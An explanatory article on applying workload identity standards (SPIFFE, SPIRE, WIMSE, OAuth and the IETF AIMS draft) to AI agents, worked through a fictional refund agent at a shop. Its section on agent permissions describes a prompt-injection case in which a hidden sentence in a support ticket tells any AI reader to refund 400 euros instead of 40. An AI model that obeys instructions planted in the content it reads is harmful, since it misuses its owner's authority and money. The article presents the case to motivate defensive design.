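# Workload Identity Standards and Autonomous AI Agents

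## What workload identity is and how AI agents came to use it

Workload identity is a way for one program to prove to another which program it is. A workload is a running piece of software, such as a process, a container or a cloud function. Programs used to identify themselves with a password, usually a long random string that a developer pasted into a configuration file. Workload identity standards replace that string with a short-lived signed document, which the program obtains automatically when it starts and renews while it runs.

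Engineers wrote these standards for ordinary back-end services and are now applying them to AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and use tools until a task ends. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a leading attempt. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman and colleagues argue that agents are workloads, so existing workload standards will work for them too.

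### A refund at Acme

Alice works in customer support at Acme, a fictional online shop. A customer files a ticket requesting a 40-euro refund, and Alice tells Acme's refund agent to settle it. The refund agent sends the ticket to a language model, consults a second Acme agent that looks up orders, and then calls another company's payments service to pay the customer.

Each of these calls arrives at a relying party, the service that receives a credential and decides whether to accept it. The decision is hardest for the payments service, which receives a request over the internet to move money out of Acme's account and must judge it from the message alone. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual contributor's draft, breaks the decision into several questions: which workload is acting, what authority it holds, who passed that authority on and through how many intermediaries,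 and which person it ultimately acts for. The payments company should also be able to answer these questions without contacting Acme when the call arrives.

The principal is the person, organisation or system whose authority an action rests on. Here that is Alice, and ultimately Acme, which lets its support staff give refunds.

### Names, credentials and permission

An identifier is a name, such as `spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent` for the refund agent. The first part, `acme.example`, names the trust domain, the set of workloads whose identities one authority issues. The rest identifies a single workload within that domain. The name is not secret, and any program can write it into a message.

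A credential is evidence that the sender has a right to the name. Authentication means checking that evidence, and a successful check confirms to the payments service that the message came from the refund agent. Authorization determines whether the refund agent may pay out money, and the service can refuse the payment even after confirming who sent the request. Delegation means giving some of one party's authority to another. For example, Alice is allowed to issue refunds, and she lets the agent issue this one for her.

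### Keys, certificates and tokens

Modern credentials use pairs of keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. The refund agent keeps its private key secret and can give its public key to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. The relying party never needs the private key, so a break-in at the payments company would not expose it.

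A public key doesn't identify its owner, so an impostor could make a key pair and claim it belongs to the refund agent. To guard against this, an authority issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given time. A service that already has the authority's public key can check any certificate from that authority, including one for a program it has never encountered.

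A JSON Web Token (JWT) holds a set of labelled fields, called claims, and a signature over them, in a form that suits web requests. The signature prevents anyone from changing the claims undetected, but anyone who obtains an ordinary signed token can read them.

Whether someone who obtains a token can use it depends on the kind of token. Suppose the refund agent writes a token into a log file by mistake and an intruder reads the log. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so the intruder could request refunds until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues warn that tokens can leak this way, through log files and crash dumps. Proof of possession prevents the intruder from using a leaked token by requiring the sender to also show control of a private key tied to it, for instance by signing each request. The intruder can't do this because the key was never written to the log.

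### From shared secrets to short-lived identities

In the older arrangement, the payments company would give Acme an API key, a fixed string sent with each request. A developer would copy it into the refund program's settings, and probably into those of other programs that used the same service. The payments company could then see that a caller had Acme's key, but not which program was calling. A thief could use the key until somebody noticed. Replacing it meant updating every program that held a copy, and any program the developers forgot would stop working. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they work for any holder, carry no identity, usually remain valid for a long time and are hard to replace.

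This became much harder to manage once companies split their applications into many small services, with platforms that start and stop copies of them all day. No person can hand a secret to each copy, but the platform has a record of what it started and can confirm each copy's identity. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes how workloads on container and cloud platforms use this confirmation to get credentials for use elsewhere, without having to manage long-lived secrets themselves. If a credential expires after an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour, and the company has less need for a system to cancel it.

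SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, was designed to give workloads one form of name and credential across different machines and clouds. The name is called a SPIFFE ID, such as the refund agent's address above. The credential, called an SVID, is a short-lived signed certificate or token that proves control of that name. Software such as SPIRE, the reference implementation, checks a workload and issues its SVID.

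Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is an IETF working group. According to IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments*, the group aims to create a common architecture for managing workload identities, to secure web requests between workloads with tokens, and to support interoperability across platforms. The SPIFFE ID is one instance of the more general WIMSE identifier. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) requires proof of possession, meaning that a workload must demonstrate that it holds the private key matching its credential.

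### OAuth and its four roles

SPIFFE and WIMSE deal mainly with who is calling, while OAuth deals with what the caller may do. OAuth is nearly two decades old, and most people have used it without knowing. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the examples of letting an application see a calendar and connecting an outside tool to a cloud account. In each case the user grants access without giving away a password.

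OAuth has four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access to the resource. Here that is Alice, within limits set by Acme, even though the money belongs to Acme. The client is the program that requests access, here the refund agent. The authorization server examines the request, may ask Alice to approve it, and issues an access token, a credential that lets the client use a service within stated limits. The resource server is that service, here the payment service.

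An access token for the refund might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.payments.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "client_id": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent",
  "aud": "https://api.payments.example",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The first line identifies the issuer, the payments company's authorization server. `aud` is the audience, the only service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time, noon UTC on 5 December 2026, in seconds since 1970. A scope is a named permission. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in `client_id` and the user it acts for in `sub`, and they require the resource server to consider both. With only Alice's name in the token, the payments service could not distinguish her own actions from the agent's. As written, the token permits refunds in general, because it does not specify the 40 euros or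 the customer.

An OAuth authorization server must identify a client before issuing it a token. Clients have often identified themselves with a fixed secret, which has all the weaknesses of an API key. In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the agent uses its workload credential instead. After that step, it is less clear when to use OAuth and when to use workload identity. According to IETF minutes, Brian Campbell, who co-wrote the draft, offered a rule of thumb in July 2026: OAuth for the outer edge of a trust domain and WIMSE for the inside. But the draft also uses OAuth tokens for calls that need not leave the company.

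### The loop inside an agent

Kasselman and colleagues describe an agent as a program in the middle, with a language model on one side and tools on the other. At Acme the loop runs like this:

1. Alice's instruction reaches the refund agent.
2. The program sends the model the context it has: the instruction, the text of the ticket, a description of the available tools and any results so far.
3. The model returns text that selects a tool, say the order lookup, with the order number to look up.
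4. The program makes the call. Another agent may be behind the tool, as it is here.
5. The result comes back, the program adds it to the context, and the loop returns to step 2.
6. When the model's output or the program's own rules bring the task to an end, the program reports to Alice.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to tools and services. With any interface, the program around the model opens the connection and presents the credential. The model only receives and produces text, so the name `refund-agent` belongs to the program. The draft also forbids giving the model any access to the agent's credentials because of prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a customer could ask for the agent's keys in a ticket, and the model could not reveal them if they were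 never in its context.

### The claim that an agent is a workload

Lombardo's *Assembly Required* traces the draft to an IETF meeting in Montreal in November 2025. Several working groups were looking at agents separately, and new proposals kept reinventing token formats and methods for managing credentials. Lombardo concluded that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." He argues that an agent needs a name, credentials, a way to authenticate and a way to obtain permission, all of which the industry has been supplying to ordinary services for years. The draft therefore shows how to combine existing protocols and where something is missing, without creating a new protocol.

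The combination is called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It is a conceptual model, not a product, and a company may spread its functions over several systems. The 6 July 2026 version has six layers, each of which depends on those below it, with policy and compliance running alongside all of them. The table lists the layers from the bottom up.

| Part of AIMS | What it means for the refund agent | Main standards |
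|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One unique name | WIMSE identifier, often a SPIFFE ID |
| Credentials | A document that ties the name to a key | Certificates and signed tokens from SPIFFE and WIMSE |
| Provisioning | Delivery and renewal of that document while the agent runs | SPIFFE, or the platform's own mechanism |
| Authentication | Proof of identity to the model, the order-lookup agent and the payments service | Mutual TLS (an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity with certificates) and signed requests |
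| Authorization | Permission to pay a refund for Alice | OAuth |
| Monitoring, observability and remediation | A record of the refund, and a way to cut off access | OpenID Shared Signals Framework |
| Policy | Acme's rules for everything above | Left to each deployment |
| Compliance | A check of the records against those rules | Left to each deployment |

Pieter Kasselman of Defakto Security, Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services, Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler, and Campbell of Ping Identity posted the first version in March 2026. Nick Steele of OpenAI and Aaron Parecki of Okta joined for later versions. In July they asked WIMSE, which Kasselman co-chairs, to adopt the draft. By 9 September the IETF's record listed it as adopted and replaced by a new document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

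Adoption means that the working group has taken over the text and will revise it. It does not make the text a standard, and the July version was intended only for "informational" status, the IETF's label for guidance. *WIMSE Interim* (Stride and Richer, 2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records that Yaron Sheffer supported the work but complained that it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He asked whether WIMSE's methods could cover an agent's needs alone, or whether OAuth was also necessary. At the July meeting, some participants objected to treating agents and workloads as the same thing.

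Some of the "existing standards" are also unfinished. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, the group's document list from June 2026, shows seven working-group documents, all still drafts. By contrast, the core of OAuth dates from 2012, and companies were already running SPIFFE in production. Lombardo's claim that practitioners already have most of what they need therefore holds better for OAuth and SPIFFE than for WIMSE.

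Still, the general approach has support well beyond the draft. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to demonstrate how identity standards can apply to agents. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that early agent deployments face decades-old identity problems and should build on the standards that already address them. *Workload Authorization Grant*, which Campbell (2026) wrote with staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and Defakto Security, proposes a way for workloads to get tokens from another company's authorization server, and gives an AI agent as the motivating case.

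Lombardo also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let workloads authenticate to their platforms without static API keys, and describes this as the AIMS model appearing in real systems. This is progress, but for an agent like Acme's it covers only the call to the model, not the call that moves the money.

Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, discusses AIMS alongside two other proposals, which were developed independently and are both named AAuth. One of them would extend OAuth. Agent identity came up repeatedly at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) thought that much of the discussion was not new, and that AI mostly brings back old, half-solved problems at greater speed and scale.

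### The assumption that agents strain

Lombardo accepts that agents carry different risks from other workloads. Some differences are matters of degree. Many agents run for only seconds or minutes, but automatic, short-lived credentials suit such programs well. A single task often crosses into other companies' systems, which is harder to manage, though ordinary services do this too. The most fundamental difference is in how to decide what an agent may do.

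An engineer setting permissions for an ordinary service can start from its code. Suppose Acme had written its refund program as conventional code that reads one order, compares the date with the returns policy, and refunds no more than the purchase price. The engineer could permit only the calls in that code and treat any other call as a sign of a bug or a break-in.

The refund agent's code is no harder to read, but the engineer learns much less from it because it is mostly the loop. The model's output determines which tools the program calls, in what order and for what amounts, and that output depends on what a customer typed into the ticket. As Lombardo puts it, an agent has no "fixed API contract". The program can call only the tools that its developers connected, and Acme can cap the size of a refund. But within those limits the engineer has to permit every refund that the agent might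 properly make, and a permission that broad also allows many improper ones.

Suppose the ticket contains a hidden sentence instructing any AI that reads it to refund 400 euros instead of 40. If the model's output follows this instruction, the refund agent requests 400 euros with genuine credentials. Proof of possession succeeds because the right program signed the request with the right key, and the token's scope, `refunds:create`, allows the refund. Unless some other limit stops the payment, it goes through even though every identity check worked correctly.

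A permission limited to the task, in this case 40 euros for this order today, would have stopped the payment. Kasselman and colleagues call the task an agent's "mission". They observe that it typically arrives in natural language, and they expect a planning step to turn it into specific permissions before the agent requests any. They leave the method for that planning outside the draft's scope. This is a large omission because an engineer works out an ordinary service's permissions once, from the code, whereas somebody or something has to work out an agent's permissions again for each task. If the model does this after reading the ticket, the hidden sentence can influence the permission as well as the payment.

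## Deciding what an agent's identity must state

A name such as `spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent` contains only Acme's domain, a department and a label that Acme chose. The team running the payments service might also want to know which language model is behind a refund request, what instructions Acme gave the model, which running copy of the agent sent the request, and whom the agent is working for. But a fact is worth including only if it would change somebody's decision, because somebody has to vouch for each added fact, it can go out of date, and it shows outsiders something about how Acme's systems work.

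### Four kinds of identity

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, divide non-human identity into four kinds, because mixing them up leads people to solve the wrong problem:

- Model identity covers the trained model: its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and the data behind it.
- Agent identity covers the way somebody has configured the model for a job. This includes its tools and its system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the program sends to the model along with each request.
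- Workload identity covers the particular process that is running now, and the machine and cloud account it runs on.
- Delegated identity covers authority that comes from a person or organisation, such as Alice's permission to issue a refund.

These can change independently. Acme could rewrite the prompt without changing the model, or start another copy of the program with the same model and prompt. SPIFFE identifies only the workload. An SVID proves that the right process is calling but, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. They also acknowledge that delegated identity is not quite a separate kind, since a model, an agent or a workload can each act on someone's authority.

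### Model and version

The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) in October 2025. The paper argues that a workload's identity confirms what it is, but that an agent's behaviour also matters. An agent's identity should therefore include its underlying model, version and capabilities, so that services can adjust access to the risk. South expected companies to begin with an "enhanced service account", which is ordinary workload identity plus fields such as `agent_model`, `agent_provider` and `agent_version`.

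In the individual IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, McGuinness (2026) gives an example of a rule that uses this data. A project tracker lets an agent edit issues only if its model is at version 7 or later, and limits agents with older models to reading. The payments service could similarly refuse refund requests from agents whose model has a known weakness to prompt injection. Without information about the model, it would have to block all of Acme's agents or none of them.

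Finding someone who can vouch for the model is harder. Acme knows which model it requested, but if another company hosts that model, only the host knows which weights produced the answer. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues note that a card offers no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model matches it. In McGuinness's draft, an "agent attester", typically the platform that runs the agent, vouches for the model. The platform is then vouching for itself, and McGuinness forbids services from treating its claim as independently verified.

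The model can also change while the agent is running. McGuinness's claim describes the main model in the agent's configuration, but the program may send some steps to other models. If the platform replaces the main model, the attester must issue new evidence before the agent gets more tokens, but the authorization server cannot detect an attester that fails to do so. Existing tokens keep the old model name until they expire, after half an hour in McGuinness's example.

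Even an accurate version number is a poor guide to risk. Two deployments of the same weights can behave differently, and a newer model might still obey the hidden sentence in the ticket. It makes sense for Acme to record the model for its own investigations and disclose it only to a service with a rule that uses it. McGuinness likewise has the authorization server pass on only what local policy requires, because model names and versions reveal how a platform works and how quickly it upgrades. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, from an April 2026 workshop, proposes keeping the model version in the company's own directory using SCIM, a standard companies already use to create and remove staff accounts across many systems.

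### System prompt, tools and memory

Suppose the refund agent's system prompt forbids refunds above the purchase price, and a developer deletes that line by accident. The model, the program and the SPIFFE ID stay the same, so the payments service doesn't detect the change. Otsuka and colleagues argue that most identity-related vulnerabilities arise in the configuration, because an attacker can inject text into a prompt, steal credentials or abuse a tool without changing the model.

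A hash would detect the deletion, because it is a short fingerprint computed from a text and any change to the text changes it. Acme could compute one from the approved prompt and tool list, and refuse a credential to any copy of the agent with a different hash. The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues allows for this, listing configuration among the signals that can affect whether an agent gets a credential and what the credential contains. The hash would be less useful to the payments service, which can't tell from a fingerprint whether a prompt is safe. The service would need a list of approved hashes from Acme, so it would still be relying on Acme's judgement.

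Acme could also put the hash in the agent's name. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), the WIMSE draft on names, includes an example whose path ends in a hash of the program's code. If Acme used a hash of its prompt in the same way, every edit to the prompt would change the agent's name, and every rule that used the old name would stop working.

Memory changes too quickly for either approach. The refund agent's context grows with each tool result, so a hash of it would be out of date one step later. A hash of the system prompt would not detect the hidden request for 400 euros, because that request arrives in the ticket. McGuinness defines no claim for the prompt, tools or memory, and leaves tool permissions to other specifications.

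### The running instance

McGuinness's draft addresses a problem that arises when a platform registers once with an authorization server and runs many agents under the same client ID. The services those agents call receive only that ID, so if one session starts sending thousands of requests, a service can either block the whole platform or accept the requests.

The draft therefore requires only one claim, an instance identifier. An instance can be a session, a task or a running process. A service that receives the identifier can slow down one runaway session and identify it in the audit log. It can also report the session to the platform, which can shut down that session without stopping the other agents.

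The platform has to vouch for this identifier because it started the agent. McGuinness forbids deriving the identifier from the agent's key, since platforms replace keys routinely and each new key would look like a new agent in the logs. Outsiders still have to trust the platform's records, because the authorization server could not detect whether the platform had given one identifier to a whole pool of agents. The identifier also reduces privacy, because a service can use it to link every request that an instance makes. McGuinness advises platforms to limit an instance's lifetime to a single task or session.

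### The operator

An agent has no legal standing, so the payments company needs to know who answers for it. Kalyanasundaram treats it as non-negotiable that every agent has a unique identity and a liable owner. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to the project NIST proposed in February, SpruceID similarly asks for the owning organisation and a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. SpruceID sells this kind of identity software, but its request is hard to dispute when money is involved.

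The trust domain usually identifies the organisation. Rosomakho and Salowey recommend using a domain name that the organisation owns, and the payments company can connect `acme.example` to its contract with Acme. Which team is responsible matters mainly to Acme, so that information belongs in Acme's directory, where it can change after a reorganisation without affecting any credential. If nobody records the team, the agent can end up like the service accounts that Kalyanasundaram criticises, which have wide permissions, no expiry date and no designated owner.

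The operator is harder to state if Acme rents the refund agent from a vendor. Sheffer raised this problem in his review of the AIMS draft, which Bu (2026) quoted on the WIMSE mailing list. He thought workload identity suited companies that build and manage their own software, but was "much less of a fit" for agents they buy or rent, because the customer may have little ability to check the agent, give it credentials or control how long its identity lasts. Acme would answer to the payments company for the refund, while the vendor would run the software and know its configuration. A single "operator" field would not show this division of roles. McGuinness offers a partial remedy by letting a company vouch for the agents it runs on someone else's platform.

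### The user or organisation served

The payments service needs Alice's identity if her role limits the refunds she can make. Kalyanasundaram requires that an agent never exceed the permissions of the user it acts for, and nobody can enforce this without knowing who the user is. Her name must therefore appear alongside the agent's, though South reports that logs often don't distinguish the two.

Acme's login system can confirm Alice's identity because it authenticated her. The agent's own claim isn't enough, since a compromised agent could name whichever employee has the highest refund limit.

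The user can change with every task. The agent may work for Alice at 10:00 and for a colleague at 10:05, and at night it may retry failed refunds on Acme's behalf, with no employee involved. It is the same agent each time, so the user belongs in the access token for the task, not in the workload credential. SpruceID similarly separates an agent's persistent identity from short-lived capabilities for each task or session. But it ties the persistent identity to hardware as well as to the organisation, which suits cloud software poorly. In McGuinness's example, the platform moves a running agent to another machine mid-session, and the agent keeps its identity.

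### One identity or many

Suppose Acme runs four identical copies, or replicas, of the refund agent on Kubernetes, a system for running containers, to handle the load. In a common setup, each replica's SPIFFE ID comes from its Kubernetes service account, the account the program runs under. All four replicas use the same account, so they share one SPIFFE ID.

*Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post by the cloud networking company Solo.io, argues that replicas can share a name when they are ordinary services but not when they are agents. Its example is an autonomous trading agent that starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. The trades are within its permissions and its keys are valid. This replica has accumulated unusual context and developed its own strategy, while three others with the same code are behaving differently. Auditors will want to know which agent made the trades and why,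 and they can't tell from a shared name. The post therefore recommends a separate SPIFFE ID for each replica, with paths that end in `/instance/001`, `/instance/002` and so on.

This argument works well for agents that accumulate memory, because each replica then has its own history. It is less convincing as a rule for all agents. The post's premise is that no two replicas are certain to behave alike, but neither are two runs of one replica, so by that reasoning every run would need a new identity. An instance number also wouldn't explain the 3 a.m. trades; auditors would need the prompts, memory and tool results that led to them.

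Kasselman and colleagues, by contrast, require exactly one WIMSE identifier for each agent. Permissions, delegation and audit records rely on that identifier staying the same for as long as the workload identity exists. This most clearly helps whoever writes the rules. The payments service can permit `refund-agent` once, and the rule still works after Kubernetes replaces a crashed replica. The Solo.io post acknowledges that writing rules is the main difficulty with its own proposal, and leaves open how anyone would write them for identities that a system creates on the fly.

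The table compares the options for Acme, assuming four replicas that handle 2,000 tickets a day between them.

| One identity for each | Audit of a bad refund | Revocation | Rules at the payments service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Identifies the refund agent, but not the replica | Stops all four replicas | One |
| Instance (replica) | Identifies the replica, which may have handled 500 tickets that day | Stops one replica | Four, which change whenever Kubernetes replaces a replica |
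| Task (ticket) | Identifies the ticket | Stops work on one ticket | 2,000 new ones a day |

Finer-grained identities help with revocation only if the fault is confined to what one identity covers. If the cause is a bad line in the shared system prompt, revoking one replica's identity achieves little, because the other three replicas have the same line and Kubernetes will start a replacement that has it too. If the cause is a malicious ticket, stopping work on that ticket may be enough.

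Rosomakho and Salowey advise against matching names by prefix unless a policy explicitly calls for it. If, as a shortcut, the rules permitted every name that begins with `spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent/`, a test version that a developer later filed under the same path could pay out real money.

The standards conflict less than the argument suggests. Rosomakho, who also co-wrote the AIMS draft, and Salowey let the issuer decide whether an identifier refers to one instance or to many. Acme could therefore treat each replica as a separate workload with one stable identifier and still comply with AIMS, but it couldn't give one replica both a service identifier and an instance identifier. If a company wants both, IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* requires the credential to contain the one identifier that the access decision needs, and allows the other to go in an additional claim,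 a separate credential or the token's serial number.

For the refund agent, the access decision is the same for all four replicas, so they should share the name `refund-agent`. The replica and ticket can go in additional fields for audit and revocation. McGuinness's tokens work roughly this way, with a shared client ID and a separate instance identifier. If one replica handled only Acme's German customers and another only its French ones, their permissions would differ, so each would need its own name.

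### Workloads, principals or something new

The dispute over replicas reflects a broader disagreement about what kind of thing an agent is. Kasselman, Lombardo and their co-authors treat it as a workload. Their best argument is that the ordinary program around the model is what communicates over the network, so a relying party can check that program's name in the usual way. The model's unpredictability makes it harder to decide what the process should be allowed to do, but not to identify it. If a service needs to know more, AIMS credentials can carry extra attributes, so no new system is required. Sheffer's point about rented agents shows a serious limit of this approach, and South adds that SPIFFE depends on control over the infrastructure where a workload runs, which an outside company doesn't have.

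Kalyanasundaram argues that agents should be principals with their own identities, permissions and audit trails, and that existing standards can support this. If an agent borrows a user's session, it gets all the user's permissions, and the logs attribute its actions to the user. If it uses a service account with a fixed secret, no specific person is accountable for it. A workload identity is short-lived and verifiable, but it mainly identifies the calling program, rather than whom the program is acting for or what they consented to. Kalyanasundaram would add tokens that carry delegation, and would have each agent registered under a named owner, reviewed regularly and eventually retired. Retiring an agent would also remove any sub-agent identities and delegations that came from it.

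In practice this is close to AIMS, since Kalyanasundaram calls workload identity a "natural foundation". The main addition is a record that outlasts the process. Workload systems can let a credential expire and keep no record of it, but an investigator may ask about `refund-agent` a year after Acme has shut it down. Sheffer also asked for retired identifiers to remain available for audits. The July version of AIMS still describes only how a credential is first issued and renewed.

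Otsuka and colleagues go much further and conclude that agent identity "must be designed from first principles". A person's body shows that whoever turns up later is the same person who enrolled, but an agent has nothing equivalent. Its configuration can change after enrollment, identical inputs can produce different outputs, and anyone with the weights can run any number of copies. A credential records what somebody checked at one moment, but the relying party cares about what the agent does afterwards. They therefore define AI identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. On this view, AIMS is only a partial answer, and they noted in April that its security sections were unfinished.

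The argument succeeds against systems for human identity but is much weaker against AIMS, which starts from workload identity. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate WIMSE and SPIFFE as ready for production, but complain that they cover identity and not authorization. Copied weights are also less of a problem for a workload credential, because a copy running elsewhere doesn't receive Acme's keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. This suggests most organisations have yet to try the existing standards, so it is poor evidence that the standards have failed. Otsuka and colleagues are right that no credential can guarantee good behaviour, but it is simpler to handle this with permissions and monitoring than to redefine identity.

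### Contents for the refund agent

The payments service needs to know the agent, operator, instance, task and user to judge the 40-euro refund and trace it later. Acme should keep any other facts in its own records unless the payments service has a rule that depends on them.

| Content | Where to state it | Who vouches for it | When it changes | Does the payments service need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
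| Agent: `refund-agent` | Identifier in the workload credential | Acme's credential issuer | Rarely | Yes, to apply its rules |
| Operator: Acme | Trust domain, `acme.example` | Acme's credential issuer, backed by the contract | Rarely | Yes, for liability |
| Responsible team | Acme's directory | Acme | After a reorganisation | No |
| Instance: one of four replicas | Additional claim | The platform that started it | Whenever Kubernetes replaces a replica | Yes, for audit and revocation |
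| Task: this ticket | Access token | Acme's ticket system | Every ticket | Yes, to limit and trace the refund |
| User: Alice | Access token | Acme's login system | Every task | Yes, to apply her limits |
| Model and version | Acme's records, or an additional claim | Acme, or the model's host | At each upgrade | Only if it has a rule about models |
| System prompt and tools | A hash that Acme checks before issuing the credential | Acme | At each release | No |
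| Memory and context | Acme's logs | Acme | Every step | No |

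## Issuing the credential with SPIFFE and SPIRE

Each running copy of the refund agent needs a credential for the name `spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent`, but a program that has just started has nothing to prove its identity with. SPIRE therefore identifies the program by inspecting it from outside. If Acme instead gave the program a password for collecting its credential, that would bring back the long-lived secret that workload identity is meant to replace.

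SPIRE has a server that signs SVIDs for the whole trust domain and an agent on every machine that hosts workloads. The SPIRE agent is an ordinary background program, not an AI agent. The programs it inspects include the refund agent.

### From machine to SVID

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how SPIRE issues an identity. On Acme's Kubernetes cluster, it would work like this:

1. An administrator creates a registration entry on the SPIRE server. The entry contains the refund agent's name and the properties a process must have to receive it.
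2. A machine joins the cluster and its SPIRE agent contacts the server. The SPIRE agent presents a token from Kubernetes, which the server validates. On Amazon's cloud it would present an identity document from Amazon instead. This step is node attestation.
3. The server gives the SPIRE agent an SVID of its own, and sends it the entries for workloads that may run on that machine.
4. The SPIRE agent creates a key pair for each entry, has the server sign a certificate for it, and stores the result.
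5. The refund agent starts and connects to the Workload API, a local socket through which programs on the machine can request SVIDs. It presents no password.
6. The SPIRE agent finds out from the operating system which process is calling. It then looks up that process's properties, such as its Kubernetes service account and container image. SPIRE calls these properties selectors, and this step is workload attestation.
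7. If the process has every selector in an entry, the SPIRE agent hands over the SVID and its private key. Otherwise it refuses.

The server signs the certificate in step 4, possibly before the refund agent has started. The inspection in step 6 only determines which process receives it, so the server relies on every SPIRE agent to give each certificate to the right process. But Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker with root access to a machine can obtain the workload identities on it. Because each SPIRE agent receives only the entries for its own machine, Acme can limit the damage by not running the refund agent on machines that run less trusted software.

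By default, certificates last an hour and JWTs five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The SPIRE agent automatically replaces a certificate halfway through its life and sends the new one over a connection that the refund agent keeps open, so the refund agent doesn't need to restart. If the server fails just before a renewal, Acme has about 30 minutes to fix it before certificates start to expire.

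Longer-lived certificates would give Acme more time. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a setting that keeps at least 24 hours of validity in reserve, but it takes effect only if certificates last at least 36 hours. A stolen key would then be useful for 36 hours instead of one.

### A registration entry for the refund agent

The administrator could register the refund agent with this command, replacing `<digest>` with the real value:

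```
spire-server entry create \
  -parentID spiffe://acme.example/ns/spire/sa/spire-agent \
  -spiffeID spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent \
  -selector k8s:ns:support \
  -selector k8s:sa:refund-agent \
  -selector k8s:container-image:registry.acme.example/refund-agent@sha256:<digest>
```

The parent ID identifies the SPIRE agents that may deliver this SVID, here all those in Acme's cluster. The three selectors require the process to run in the `support` namespace (a subdivision of the cluster), under the `refund-agent` service account, and in a container started from a specific image (a package of files). The image selector identifies the image by its digest, a hash of the package, so a new version of the code gets no SVID until somebody registers it.

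This adds a step to each release but doesn't change the agent's name. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains that several entries can assign the same SPIFFE ID. Acme can add an entry for the new image before a release and delete the old entry afterwards, and the payments service's rules continue to work throughout.

Looser entries are easier to maintain but match more programs. One example in the same guide has the namespace as its only selector, so every program in that namespace would receive the name. The `container-image` selector matches the image of the calling container, whereas `pod-image` matches an image anywhere in the pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes runs together. With `pod-image`, a helper container next to the refund agent could also get the agent's SVID.

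### What the SVID proves

When the refund agent presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key, the payments company can verify that Acme's signing authority assigned the name `refund-agent` to that key and that the certificate hasn't expired. If the payments company also trusts how Acme runs SPIRE, it can infer that the key went to a process that matched a registration entry.

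The payments service can't check the entry. The core SPIFFE specification requires an SVID to contain only a SPIFFE ID and a signature, with a public key optional. The image digest stays on Acme's server, so the certificate looks the same whether Acme required all three selectors or only the namespace.

The specification also warns that a statement can be true when an SVID is issued and false when someone uses it. An attacker who takes over the refund agent ten minutes after it receives its certificate can use a valid identity. The certificate also doesn't identify a particular replica, because two replicas on the same machine can receive the same certificate and key from the SPIRE agent's store. The certificate contains nothing about the model, the prompt, Alice or the 40 euros.

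Operators choose their own trust domain names and no central body checks them, so anyone could set up a SPIRE server for `acme.example`. The payments service would reject that server's certificates only because it already has the real Acme's public keys.

### Certificates and two kinds of token

SVIDs come in three forms. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* puts exactly one SPIFFE ID in an X.509 certificate, the type that secure websites use. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* puts the ID in an ordinary signed token. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID*, the newest form, is a version of WIMSE's Workload Identity Token that also contains the workload's public key.

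| | X.509 | JWT | WIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it authenticates | A connection | A request | A request |
| Can a thief use a copy without the private key? | No | Yes, until it expires | No |
| Lifetime | One hour by default | Five minutes by default | Typically minutes to hours |
| Does it specify which service may accept it? | No | Yes, always | No, the separate proof of possession does this |
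| Support in SPIRE | On by default | On by default | Experimental, off by default |

The JWT is the riskiest because it is a bearer token, so a service that receives one can present it to another service. If the refund agent's token listed both the order-lookup agent and the payments service as audiences, the order-lookup agent could present it to the payments service and appear to be the refund agent. The specification strongly recommends a single audience for this reason. The danger is greater when the recipient is an AI agent, because a malicious ticket might influence it.

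A WIT prevents this because the recipient doesn't have the private key. However, a service might treat the WIT as an ordinary JWT and accept it without checking that the sender holds the key. The specification therefore forbids sending a WIT in the HTTP header that normally carries bearer tokens.

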